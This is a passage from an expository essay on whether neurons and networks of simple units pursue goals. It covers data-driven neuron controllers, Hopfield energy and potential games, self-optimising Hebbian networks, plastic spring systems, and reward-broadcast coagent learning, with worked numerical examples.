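*The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024) also describes a feedback loop from a neuron's output to its input. It proposes that neurons, especially those beyond the early sensory areas, steer their surroundings towards a desired state instead of seeking excitation. These surroundings include the other neurons in the circuit and longer loops that run out through the muscles and back through the senses.

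In their simplest case, the neuron's input $x$ at the next moment depends on its input now and its output $u$ now:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t .$$

The number $a$ describes how the input $x$ would change without the neuron's influence, and $b$ describes how strongly the neuron affects it. The neuron's objective is to bring $x$ to zero. If $a$ is greater than 1, any disturbance grows unless the neuron counteracts it. An engineer who knew $a$ and $b$ would set the output to $-(a/b)\,x$, but a neuron has no access to either number. Moore and colleagues therefore use direct data-driven control, which calculates the output from past experience without a model of the surroundings. This works because every new combination of input, output and next input is a weighted sum of old ones, as long as the old ones are varied enough.

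Suppose $a$ is 2, $b$ is 1, and the neuron has had two experiences. Negative outputs stand for firing below the usual rate.

| | Input | Output | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experience | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second experience | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Now | 4 | to be found | 0 (the target) |

Adding −2 times the first row to 6 times the second gives the required input of 4 and next input of 0, with an output of −8. This output is correct, since 2 × 4 − 8 = 0, and the calculation didn't use $a$ or $b$. The neuron wouldn't have to store each experience. Moore and colleagues show that running averages of how inputs, outputs and next inputs vary together are enough.

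This method can stop learning once it succeeds. When the neuron always responds with −2 times its input, every experience ends at zero, and any surroundings in which $a$ is twice $b$ would produce the same record. If the surroundings then change, the neuron can't discover how. In a simulation by Moore and colleagues, the surroundings changed at step 25, but nothing seemed wrong until a small jolt at step 55, after which the input swung away from its target and often kept going. When Moore and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to the output, the controller learned the new surroundings and recovered.

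A neuron that keeps its own input at a target is pursuing a local objective, even if its output affects that input through the outside world. It could do this through a muscle that moves the eyes or through a neighbouring cell, and the two routes are equivalent in the model.

### The evidence for control

Moore and colleagues' best result concerns the timing of spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal. In many synapses, a spike that arrives just before the receiving neuron fires strengthens the connection, and one that arrives just after weakens it. Hebb's idea explains the strengthening but not the weakening, since an input that arrives too late to cause the firing has no obvious relevance to it. If the neuron's output loops back to affect its inputs, the late input may result from the neuron's own spike and so carry information about how well the neuron is controlling its surroundings.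 The formula for the best connection weight has one term for inputs that precede outputs and a smaller, negative term for inputs that follow them. This matches the finding that the weakening is usually smaller than the strengthening, though the simple model does not reproduce the full time course.

Dmitri Chklovskii, whose laboratory developed the model, says in an interview with The Transmitter (2025) that he did not know beforehand that it would explain this. He adds that the time window should match the length of the loop. A window of milliseconds fits a loop of one or two synapses, while some synapses in the cerebellum have windows of around 100 milliseconds, which would suit a much longer loop.

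The model also explains why a neuron fires at almost exactly the same moments each time an experimenter injects the same fluctuating current, but fires erratically under a constant current. In the model, a constant input makes all past experiences alike, so the neuron's calculation breaks down. The usual explanation for the erratic firing is random noise in the cell's ion channels. To test between these explanations, Moore and colleagues suggest adding very small fluctuations to the constant current and measuring how precision returns. They also suggest that unreliable synapses, which theorists usually treat as a problem, may supply the noise their controller needs.

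Moore and colleagues' evidence from temporal filters is weaker. They reanalysed recordings from flies, mice, rats and a salamander, and found that neurons change the weight they give to their own recent spikes when the statistics of the input change. Theories of efficient coding, on which neurons transmit as much information as they can, don't predict this. But they estimated the filters from the recordings rather than deriving them from a control objective, so the result doesn't show that the filters adapt as a good controller's would. In all these experiments, the neurons were also cut off from the loop they supposedly control.

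Two of the cell types, salamander retinal ganglion cells and fruit fly smell receptors, are at the edge of the nervous system, where the control model fits worst. Chklovskii himself says it's not very useful to think of a retinal ganglion cell as a controller. Its output would have to travel through the brain, move the eyes or body and return as light, and the delay may be too long for the cell to learn from. He suggests such cells analyse their inputs as if they could control them. Pughe-Sanford and colleagues' theory comes from his group. Motor neurons fit the model best, since they drive a muscle directly and may get feedback on the result.

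A single neuron can affect an animal's behaviour. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which rodents learned to report the electrical stimulation of a single neuron in the cortex, and others in which stimulating a single motor neuron in the cortex moved the whiskers. These experiments don't establish that the neuron adjusts itself according to feedback from those effects.

In an interview with Brain Inspired, *BI 205 Dmitri Chklovskii* (2025), Chklovskii proposed directly testing whether a neuron is a controller by blocking its output synapses while leaving it free to fire. A neuron that only processes its inputs should carry on as before, but a controller should start to change because its actions no longer have any effect. He suggested trying this on a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular spot. He called the theory "still a hypothesis"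 and said that nobody had done a decisive experiment.

A 2012 mouse study, *Competition from newborn granule cells does not drive axonal retraction*, comes fairly close to Chklovskii's test. The researchers silenced the output of granule cells, another type of cell in the hippocampus, over a long period and found no significant change in the cells' basic membrane and spiking properties. This counts slightly against the controller view, but they tested the cells in brain slices and did not record whether their responses had changed in a living animal, as the test requires. Later theoretical work has taken up the idea of control. For example, *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (2025) treats spikes as signals that steer a downstream system, but it is another model and doesn't test whether real neurons do this.

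### Fitting an objective and having a goal

These theories show that some of a neuron's behaviour is what we would expect if it were optimising something. They are useful when one assumption connects facts that had seemed unrelated, as Moore and colleagues' does. But the same facts can usually fit several objectives. The salamander recordings, for instance, first served as evidence that retinal cells predict. Moore and colleagues' formula also includes a penalty for producing output, and they suggest that differences in this penalty might explain why synapses in different studies follow different timing rules. Because the penalty can be adjusted, the theory is harder to refute.

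A good fit also doesn't reveal the mechanism. *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control* (2024) takes a simple system of nerve and muscle that behaves like an optimal controller and constructs different circuits that would all produce that behaviour. Only recordings from the neurons could show which circuit the system uses.

To claim that evolution shaped neurons to serve an objective, we would need to know what goes wrong for the animal when they serve it badly. A 2026 mouse experiment illustrates part of this. Activity in a hippocampal neuron switches on a protein called NPAS4, which rearranges the inhibitory synapses on that neuron. In *NPAS4 refines spatial and temporal firing in CA1 pyramidal neurons*, researchers removed the protein from scattered cells and recorded them as the mice moved along a track. The altered cells fired less in their preferred spot and more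 elsewhere, and that spot shifted around. The protein therefore seems to help the cell signal where the animal is, which would be useful to the animal. It is unknown whether the protein brings the cell's own input closer to some target.

Chklovskii accepts that this is a gap in the theory. He says that any feedback system must be stable, but that a neuron whose only objective was stability could "just lie down and die". Beyond stability, he says, neurons do whatever the genes have left to the brain, and he doesn't know what their objectives are or where their targets come from.

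If we judge goals by behaviour alone, a neuron's most plausible goal is a steady firing rate. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues found in 1998 that blocking activity in cultured neurons for two days strengthened their excitatory synapses, while making the neurons overactive weakened those synapses. *Synergies between synaptic and HCN channel plasticity dictates firing rate homeostasis* models a neuron that can stabilise its firing rate by adjusting its ion channels along with its synapses. Such a neuron has a goal in the same limited sense as a thermostat. Because a neuron that receives too much stimulation makes itself harder to stimulate, firing in response to stimulation is not its goal.

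### What artificial units leave out

The standard unit of an artificial network descends from McCulloch and Pitts's. It adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a fixed function and outputs the result immediately. As Moore and colleagues point out, it has no memory of earlier inputs and no feedback from its own past output. It also lacks dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In the simulations of *Spatially dispersed synapses yield sharply‐tuned place cell responses through dendritic spike initiation*, spikes that start in these branches help to make a place cell respond sharply to one location. Engineers can add memory and feedback by wiring units into loops, but these are then properties of the network, not the unit.

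Moore and colleagues also contrast their neuron, which learns from its own inputs, with an artificial unit that depends on an error signal from the rest of the network. That difference may be smaller than they thought, since MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) reports evidence that the brain also sends individual neurons feedback suited to each one.

Once training has fixed its weights, an artificial unit fits the commenter's description much better than a living neuron does. It responds when stimulated and doesn't compensate if it loses half its inputs. This weakens the comment's comparison. If neurons regulate their own firing, and perhaps their inputs, then the brain is an agent built from small regulators, and it can't by itself show that units which regulate nothing would also combine into an agent. Braitenberg's crossed vehicle is better evidence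 for that, because its wheel units only match their speed to a signal, but its behaviour is far simpler.

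## When do local rules optimise something for the whole?

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that individually regulate nothing but can together improve a score defined for the whole network. His result holds only under certain conditions, and small changes to them show how local rules can fail to optimise anything.

### Hopfield's energy

Each unit in Hopfield's network has a state $s_i$, which is either +1 or −1. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how strongly unit $j$ influences unit $i$, and no unit influences itself. The units take turns in random order. On its turn, a unit adds up its weighted inputs, a sum that physicists call its local field,

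$$h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

and switches to +1 if the field is positive or −1 if it is negative. If the field is exactly zero, we can let the unit stay as it is. Every state of the whole network also has an energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The energy is low when units with a positive link agree and units with a negative link differ. The sum is halved because it counts each pair twice.

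Suppose that unit $i$ changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ and nothing else changes. The only terms affected are those containing $s_i$. Some contain $w_{ij}$, the influence of the other units on unit $i$, and the rest contain $w_{ji}$, its influence on them. If the weights are symmetric, so that $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, the two groups are equal and together contribute $-s_i h_i$ to the energy. The change in energy is then

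$$\Delta E = -(s_i' - s_i)\, h_i .$$

A unit flips only to match the sign of its field, so each flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. A network of $N$ units has only $2^N$ states, so the flipping must eventually stop, in a state where no single flip can lower the energy. Each unit pursues only the local objective of agreeing with its field, but its flips also lower the energy, a global objective that no unit receives or calculates.

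Like Watson's ball, the network can settle in a state that does not have the lowest possible energy. For example, a network of four units could have $w_{12} = w_{34} = 2$, $w_{13} = 1$ and no other links. In the state (+,+,−,−), both strong links are satisfied and the weak one is not, so the energy is −(2 + 2 − 1) = −3.

| Unit | State | Local field | Energy if this unit alone flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
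| 1 | + | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | + | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | − | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | − | −2 | 1 |

Every unit already matches its field, so the network is stuck. The state (+,+,+,+) has an energy of −5, but reaching it would require flipping both units 3 and 4, and flipping either one first would raise the energy. The weak link never determines whether a unit flips, because a weight of 2 always outweighs it. From a random start, the network therefore ends at an energy of −3 half the time.

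In 1985, Hopfield and David Tank used the same process to look for short routes between cities, choosing weights that penalised long or impossible routes. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) note in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* that, with ten cities, the network found one of the two shortest routes in only about half of the trials.

### When the rules go round in circles

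Hopfield's result depends on the weights being symmetric, although the proof uses symmetry in only one step. With two units and weights $w_{12} = 1$ and $w_{21} = -1$, unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1. From (+,+), unit 2 flips to give (+,−), unit 1 flips to give (−,−), unit 2 flips to give (−,+), and unit 1 flips back to (+,+), so the cycle repeats forever. Each unit follows its own rule every time it flips, but the energy formula gives zero in all four states, so no flip lowers the energy.

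Updating units one at a time also matters. If two units with symmetric weights of 1 start in different states and update simultaneously, each copies the other's previous state, so they swap states for ever. Hopfield deliberately had his units update one at a time to represent the delays and noise of real nervous systems.

### Potential games

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general form of this argument in *Potential Games* (1996). Let $u_i$ be the payoff of player $i$, and let $a_{-i}$ stand for the choices of all the others. A game has an exact potential if some function $\Phi$ of everyone's choices satisfies

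$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i})$$

whenever one player switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. In other words, the player who moves gains exactly as much as the potential rises. With a finite number of outcomes, players who take turns to improve their own payoffs must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing alone.

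Hopfield's network is a game of this kind if each unit's payoff is $s_i h_i$. When a unit flips to match its field, its payoff rises by $2|h_i|$ and the energy falls by the same amount, so the potential is the negative of the energy. The pair in which one unit copies and the other opposes has no potential. Each of the four moves in the cycle raises the moving unit's payoff by 2, so a potential would have to rise by 8 over a full cycle, but it would also have to return to its starting value because the units end in the state they started in.

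A potential can rise while the players end up with lower payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total welfare | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 2 |
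| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

If both players start by cooperating, the first to defect gains 2 and raises the potential from 0 to 2. The other player then gains 1 by defecting too, which raises the potential to 3. Their selfish moves have maximised the potential, a quantity that describes both players together, but have reduced their total welfare from 6 to 2. Local rules can therefore optimise something without producing a good result for the whole.

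In Hopfield's network the potential and the welfare rise together. Each symmetric link gives the same payoff to the units at both ends, so the payoffs of all units add up to $-2E$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the first defector gains 2 but the other player loses 3, so the total falls. Even in the network, a unit can be left worse off when a neighbour stops matching it in order to match a more strongly linked unit. Unlike in an ecosystem, where nobody chooses the payoffs, designers of artificial systems can sometimes choose rewards that make selfish moves increase the total.

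### Agents that change their own links

Even when selfish moves raise total welfare, the whole can get stuck, as the four units did. In *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (2011), Watson, Mills and Buckley asked what happens when the members of such a network can also change their links. The members might be people who choose their friends or firms that choose their trading partners. A person who disagrees with some friends can change their opinion or spend more time with the friends who already agree.

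An agent gets $w_{ij}s_i s_j$ from its link with agent $j$. If it wants a higher payoff immediately, with everyone's state as it is, it has to raise the weight when the two states agree and lower it when they differ. With a small fixed step $r$, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = r\, s_i s_j ,$$

which is Hebb's rule for units whose states are +1 and −1. Nobody has told the agents to learn in this way. Each is only making its present situation a little more comfortable, and both agents at the ends of a link prefer the same change.

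The current sign of the weight makes no difference. Suppose two agents agree despite a link of −0.4, which favours disagreement. The link gives each a penalty of 0.4. Changing it to −0.3 reduces the penalty to 0.3 and makes the agents a little more likely to agree in future. Selfish changes to links thus reinforce whatever the agents are already doing, which does not obviously improve anything.

Changing the standard would also be an easy way to get a better score. Watson and colleagues prevented this by dividing each weight into an original part, which never changes, and a learned part, which starts at zero. Both parts affect what the agents do, but only the original part counts towards the score.

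The agents must change both their states and their links selfishly, with the links changing much more slowly. The network must have many stable states at the start, and something must disturb it repeatedly so that it visits many of them while the links are still changing. Without the disturbances, the network would settle in the first stable state it reached, and the changing links would keep it there.

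Watson and colleagues simulated two networks. One had 120 agents with about eight links each, whose weights were set at random to +1 or −1, so that no state could satisfy them all. The other had 100 agents in 20 modules of five, with a weight of 1 on links within a module and 0.01 on links between modules. The agents in each module soon settle into the same state, but the links between modules are often too weak to bring different modules into the same state. This network has $2^{20}$ stable states, about a million, and the best two are those with every agent at +1 or every agent at −1.

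In each round, the simulation set all the agents to random states, let the network settle, and then changed every link by one small step. With its original links, the modular network reached a best state in 0.08% of rounds. After 150 rounds of changing links, it did so in 95.8%. It first reached a best state after about 76 rounds on average, compared with about 1,010 when the links stayed fixed. Nobody knew the random network's best state, but after 500 rounds, the state it reached most often scored better than 99.56% of the states it had found before.

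### Why the better states win

Part of the reason is that better states are usually easier to reach. If all million stable states of the modular network had been equally likely, a random start would have led to one of the best two about once in 500,000 rounds. In the simulation, this happened about once in 1,250 rounds (0.08%), some 400 times as often. Watson, Mills and colleagues, in *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*, attribute this to the network's links each involving only two units. A single flip affects at most $N$ of about $N^2$ links, which limits how steeply the energy can fall. A very deep valley therefore tends to be wide, so more starting points lead into it. Each visit to a state then widens its valley through Hebb's rule and narrows the others, so the states that were visited most at first come to be visited even more often.

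This can't be the whole explanation, because the modular network usually found a best state long before it could have visited one by chance. The rest comes from generalisation. Suppose that in a typical stable state, 14 of the 20 modules are at +1 and 6 are at −1. Then 106 of the 190 pairs of modules agree and 84 differ. The modules in the minority change from round to round, so over many rounds every pair agrees about 56% of the time. Hebb's rule therefore slowly makes every link between modules more positive. With the simulation's step of 0.002, about 43 such rounds would double the original strength of 0.01. The state that fits all of these strengthened links is the one in which all 20 modules agree, even if the network has never been in it.

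Like the strengthened link in Watson's small example, the learned links get the network over a ridge between two valleys by leading agents to make moves that are worse for them by the original standard. The average agent ends up better off, but some agents may not.

The process works only if the better states already come up more often than the worse ones. In the four-unit network above, the states with energies of −3 and −5 come up equally often, so Hebb's rule would raise the link between units 1 and 3 as often as lower it, and at first wouldn't favour the better state. Watson and colleagues also point out that a state can't benefit if it isn't an equilibrium, however good it is. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so reinforcing it doesn't change total welfare. For networks with asymmetric links, they conjecture that better equilibria still tend to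 have wider valleys on average, but they didn't test this.

The speed of learning also matters. Weber and colleagues simulated a network of 100 units in modules of five, with positive and negative links, and tried 72 learning rates with 2,000 sets of random starts each. When learning was too slow, little changed in the thousand rounds allowed. When it was too fast, the network settled on states that were worse than average, because learning from the first few states it passed through overwrote the original constraints. At the best rate, the network settled on far better states than it had before learning.

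| Energy below the original average by more than | Without learning | After learning at the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.5% | 99.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.8% | 93.7% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 65.4% |

Searching without learning, recording every result and keeping the best would do about as well as the last row. If each round without learning has a 0.1% chance of finding such a state, a thousand rounds will include at least one success about 63% of the time. Learning removes the need to keep records, because the network ends up in the good state and returns to it by itself.

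Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights*, found the same effect in networks with 10,000 units, whereas the earlier studies they list used at most 400. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) gives a method for turning any satisfiability problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into the weights of such a network. But the network may never find the best solution, and Weber and colleagues say it can't compete with specialised solvers.

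### Springs that give way

None of this requires agents with payoffs. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) simulated masses on a flat surface with springs between them. A real spring is slightly plastic, so its natural length slowly increases if it is held stretched for a long time. Suppose a spring with a stiffness of 10 and a natural length of 10 is stretched to 12. Its energy is half the stiffness times the square of the stretch, or 20. If its natural length creeps to 11, the energy falls to 5. The masses move quickly and the springs' natural lengths change slowly, but both changes reduce the same energy, just as selfish changes to states and links both raise the same payoff.

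Buckley and colleagues showed that springs can store a memory. They left a system of 15 masses in one arbitrary resting position while the springs crept. Afterwards, the masses returned to that position from more than 98% of random starts. With 300 masses and repeated disturbances, the system increasingly settled into unusually good resting positions. To score these fairly, the researchers moved each final arrangement to a copy of the system with the original springs and let it settle. In eight of ten runs, the result was more than three standard deviations better than the original average.

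In another version, two sets of springs pulled on the same masses. Perfectly elastic springs represented a problem in the environment, and much weaker plastic springs represented the learner. By the end, the plastic springs exerted no force on the resting masses, so the final arrangement was a stable solution to the problem set by the elastic springs alone. Again, eight of ten runs beat the average by more than three standard deviations. In a harder version with two-valued states, similar to Hopfield's units, eight of ten runs beat the average by more than four standard deviations.

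Buckley and colleagues argue that natural selection is therefore not the only process that can produce adaptation without a designer. Their simulations support this if adaptation means, as they define it, getting better at solving a problem with experience. A biologist who takes adaptation to mean organs that help an animal survive could reasonably object that springs have no such organs. Buckley and colleagues also set out several limits. The disturbances must be rare enough for the system to settle but frequent enough for it to visit a fair sample of resting positions. The problem also needs a structure that the connections can capture. In the simulations, both the problem and the learner consist of forces between pairs of masses, so correlations between pairs are a good guide. They could be a poor guide to a problem that depended on three or more things at once.

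Nobody knows how often these conditions occur in nature. A 2022 workshop abstract, also titled *Natural Induction*, suggested that the process may be ubiquitous, in networks from chemical reactions to whole societies. The 2024 paper doesn't claim even that the conditions are common. The abstract also warned that constant pressure, such as a company's relentless pursuit of profit, makes a system forget what it has learned, and described this as the counterpart of learning too much from too few examples.

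### A worm's wiring

A more relevant test for the question about neurons uses the wiring of a real nervous system. Biologists have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Morales and Froese (2020), in *The distribution of inhibitory neurons in the C. elegans connectome*, built a Hopfield network from 280 of these neurons and their 5,609 connections. They made about 26% of the connections inhibitory (negative), based on the chemicals each neuron releases. As a control, they placed the same number of negative connections at random.

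Each of the ten runs per condition had a thousand rounds without learning, a thousand with Hebb's rule and a thousand more without it. Learning lowered the energy by a similar proportion in both networks. The network with the worm's own arrangement of inhibition reached lower energies than the control both before and after learning. Although the paper's title credits the arrangement with helping self-optimisation, Morales and Froese acknowledge that it didn't significantly increase the improvement from learning. The arrangement was also partly guesswork, because the chemistry of 107 of the 280 neurons was mixed or unclear, and they arbitrarily made half of those neurons inhibitory.

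The gain from learning was modest until Morales and Froese linked every neuron to every other with connections that started at zero and could then grow. The network then had 79,089 connections, more than 90% of which have no anatomical counterpart in the adult worm. They suggest that the extra connections might represent those that a young worm loses as it matures, or chemical signals that spread between nearby neurons. Symmetry may also help explain the larger gain. Most synapses work in one direction, so Hopfield's proof doesn't apply to the worm's network, which did not always settle. When every pair of neurons has connections both ways, Hebb's rule changes both by the same amount and gradually makes the network more symmetric.

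### Is a better-coordinated network pursuing a goal?

Weber and colleagues follow Watson in treating such a network as a model of minimal agency, because it gives up short-term gains for larger ones later. It also seems to have a goal in the behavioural sense, because after learning, the modular network reaches one of the best states from almost any starting point and returns after almost any disturbance.

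But a marble in a bowl does that too. Before learning, the network's energy landscape had many separate dips, like an egg box. Learning has turned it into something close to a single bowl, so by this measure the network has become more like the marble. It gives up short-term gains only as measured by the original weights. Every move is downhill under the forces that actually act on the units, as Watson and colleagues make clear in their review's comparison with a rolling ball.

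A better test would be to change the problem after the network has solved it. Suppose we reverse the original links between one half of the modules and the other, so that the two halves are opposed in the best state. By then, the learned links between modules are much stronger than the original 0.01, so the network keeps returning to its old solution. Each return strengthens that solution further, because Hebb's rule reinforces the states the network visits regardless of how well they satisfy the original links. Like Braitenberg's vehicle with tape over one sensor, the network would keep failing without any part of it detecting the failure.

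The springs that solve an external problem come closer to having a goal about the world, because which arrangements are good depends on something outside the learner. But the environment in that simulation is only another set of springs pulling on the same masses, and the problem happens to be one of reducing stress. Avoiding a predator or finding food is not generally a matter of reducing stress between an animal's parts.

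Good coordination can be harmful. In a network whose links are all positive, energy is lowest when every unit is on or every unit is off. If the units were neurons, the first state would resemble a seizure and the second would be no activity at all. The worm's network also has negative connections, so its best states are less extreme, but their low energy doesn't show that they would help a worm find bacteria to eat. Morales and Froese gave their network no body or surroundings, and they say it would need a simulated worm's body before anyone could test whether self-optimisation improves behaviour.

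## How do parts that see only their own inputs learn from results in the world?

Hopfield's units can settle into a mutually consistent state without receiving any signal about the outside world. To find food, however, a network's parts must receive and use information about the results of its behaviour. Suppose a worm finds bacteria after its neurons have been active for ten seconds. Some of that activity turned the worm the right way, some turned it the wrong way, and much of it made no difference. Credit assignment is difficult because the signals at a neuron's own synapses are not enough to determine which of these effects its activity had.

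Units that see only their own inputs can learn from results in the world if they all receive the same number reflecting those results, behave somewhat randomly, and have plenty of time to learn.

### One reward for every unit

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard rule for such units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $z$ and fires with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its output $s$ is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. Once all the units have acted, the environment returns a reward $R$, and every unit receives the same $R$. Each weight then changes by

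$$\Delta w = \alpha R\,(s - p)\,x ,$$

where $x$ is the input at that connection and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate.

The rule follows from asking how the expected reward depends on one weight. Let $R_1$ be the average reward on trials when this unit fires and $R_0$ the average when it stays silent, with the same input and with the other units behaving as they currently do. The expected reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$. The weight affects it only through $p$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to the weight is $p(1-p)x$, so the slope of the expected reward is

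$$p(1-p)\,x\,(R_1 - R_0).$$

The unit has no access to $R_1$ or $R_0$, and it can't compare them on a single trial because it can't both fire and stay silent. But over many trials, its average weight change reflects the difference between them. The unit fires with probability $p$, and when it does, its weight changes by $\alpha R_1(1-p)x$ on average. It stays silent with probability $1-p$, and the average change is then $-\alpha R_0\,p\,x$. The expected change per trial is the sum of these two changes, each weighted by its probability, which equals $\alpha$ times the slope.

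The gradient of the expected reward is the list of these slopes, one for each weight in the network. If every unit follows the rule separately, then on average their combined changes move the weights up the gradient. No unit needs information about how the others are connected, because their behaviour is already part of $R_1$ and $R_0$.

For example, suppose two units each have one input of 1 and a weight of 0, so each fires half the time. The reward is 3 if only the first unit fires, 1 if only the second fires or both do, and 0 if neither does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the four equally likely outcomes have these effects:

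| Units that fire | Reward | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 3 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Second only | 1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Both | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average | 1.25 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 |

The average weight changes match the gradient. The reward is 1.5 higher on average when the first unit fires and 0.5 lower when the second fires. Multiplying these differences by $p(1-p) = 0.25$ and by the learning rate gives 0.0375 and −0.0125. If only the first unit fires on the first trial, the weights become 0.15 and −0.15, and the expected reward rises from 1.25 to about 1.33.

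A single trial can still change a weight in the wrong direction. When both units fire, the second reduces the reward from 3 to 1, but the rule increases its weight because the reward is positive. Williams allows each unit to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its recent average. This doesn't affect the average change in the weight, because the baseline can't depend on whether the unit fired. With a baseline of 1.25, the second weight would fall by 0.0125 when both units fire. Baselines also prevent some permanent mistakes. Without one, if the reward is always positive, a single unit's weight drifts like a biased random walk and can end up fixed on the worse output.

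When a reward comes late, as it often does, each connection can keep a running total of $(s-p)x$ and multiply it by the reward at the end of the episode. Williams found this version especially slow, because it spreads credit evenly over everything the unit did, including actions long before anything relevant happened.

Andrew Barto had studied similar units in 1985 and called them "self-interested". Each unit learns only to increase the reward it receives, a single number that could be described as another of its inputs. Because this number depends on what the whole network has achieved in the environment, it conveys the global objective to every unit. If an engineer tied the reward to a different result, the same units would work towards that result instead, with no change in their rule.

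### Coagent networks

Most actions have consequences that unfold over time, and a component may be more complicated than a unit that fires or doesn't. In 2011 Philip Thomas and Barto extended the argument to networks of coagents, short for "conjugate agents". Each coagent is a small reinforcement learner (a program that adjusts its behaviour to get more reward) and treats the other coagents as part of its environment.

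Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, gave the first complete proof. The 2011 proof covered only two coagents. It also defined a simplified problem for each coagent without showing that this was the problem the coagent actually faced. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and let $G_t$ be the discounted total from time $t$ onwards. Coagent $i$ receives input $x_t$ and chooses output $u_t$ with a probability $\pi_i$ that depends on its parameters $\theta_i$. Its local policy gradient is

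$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \frac{\partial \ln \pi_i(x_t, u_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\right].$$

For the firing unit above, the last factor is $(s-p)x$. The theorem is that $\nabla J = (\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m)$, so if every coagent ascends its own local gradient, the network ascends the global gradient $\nabla J$.

This depends on several assumptions:

- All coagents receive the same rewards, and their probabilities vary smoothly with their parameters.
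- The environment's next state depends only on its present state and the network's action.
- The parameters stay fixed while the coagents gather experience for an update.
- In the basic theorem, the network has no loops and no two coagents share parameters.

The third assumption matters because a coagent's environment changes whenever the other coagents learn. Kostas and colleagues relax the ban on loops and let coagents act at different rates, which suits neurons better than a network whose parts all update at the same time. They also show that if the learning steps shrink suitably and some technical conditions hold, the expected reward converges and its gradient goes to zero.

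A zero gradient means only that no small change would help. For instance, two units might each receive a reward of 3 if both fire, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If each fires 30% of the time, a unit averages 0.9 by firing and 1.4 by staying silent. Both will tend to learn to stay silent, though they would do better if both always fired. Units with a common reward are players in a potential game whose potential is that reward, and they can get stuck at a local optimum, as Hopfield's network does.

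### Why large networks learn slowly

The theorem describes averages, but a network has to learn from particular trials. Suppose that each of $N$ units fires half the time and adds 1 to the reward when it does. With a baseline of $N/2$, a learning rate of 1 and inputs of 1, the change in one unit's weight is

$$\left(s_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(s_i - \tfrac12\right)\sum_{j \neq i}\left(s_j - \tfrac12\right).$$

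The first term is always ¼, the unit's correct share of the credit. The second term depends on what the other units did on that trial. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac14\sqrt{N-1}$. In a network of 101 units, this noise is ten times as large as the signal, and a unit has to average 100 trials to make them equal. With 10,001 units, it has to average 10,000.

In *Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023) call this one of the approach's chief disadvantages and test how serious it is. They trained 40 coagents to control a simulated four-legged "ant". Of these, 32 passed binary signals to the other eight, which moved the ant's joints. The coagents got no error signals from one another. Over 100 runs, the network scored 4,187 on average, well above the 2,600 that Kostas and colleagues took to indicate reasonable walking. Networks trained by a standard method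 that uses backpropagation scored 5,742. Noise isn't the only reason for the gap, because the standard method also uses each piece of experience several times, while the coagents used it only once. The experiment shows that the rule can handle a hard task with 40 components, though a brain has vastly more.

### Dopamine and more specific signals

The brain has something that looks like a broadcast reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error,

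$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state}),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $V$ is the total reward the animal can expect from a state. A monkey that unexpectedly gets a drop of juice has a positive error, and its dopamine neurons fire more. Once it has learned that a light precedes the juice, they respond to the light and no longer to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due.

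In *Training spiking neural networks for reinforcement learning*, Aenugu (2020) treats model neurons as coagents and sends them all this error instead of the raw reward. When the error is positive, the resulting rule strengthens connections between cells that were both active, as Hebb proposed, and when it is negative, the rule weakens them. With Hebb's rule alone, Hopfield's network kept returning to a solution that no longer worked. Broadcasting the error could correct this, because the network would begin to unlearn a habit once that habit earned less reward than expected.

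Recordings of dopamine neurons don't show that the cells receiving dopamine follow Aenugu's rule. If those cells all received a single error signal, they would also have the same noise problem as any large network whose units share one reward.

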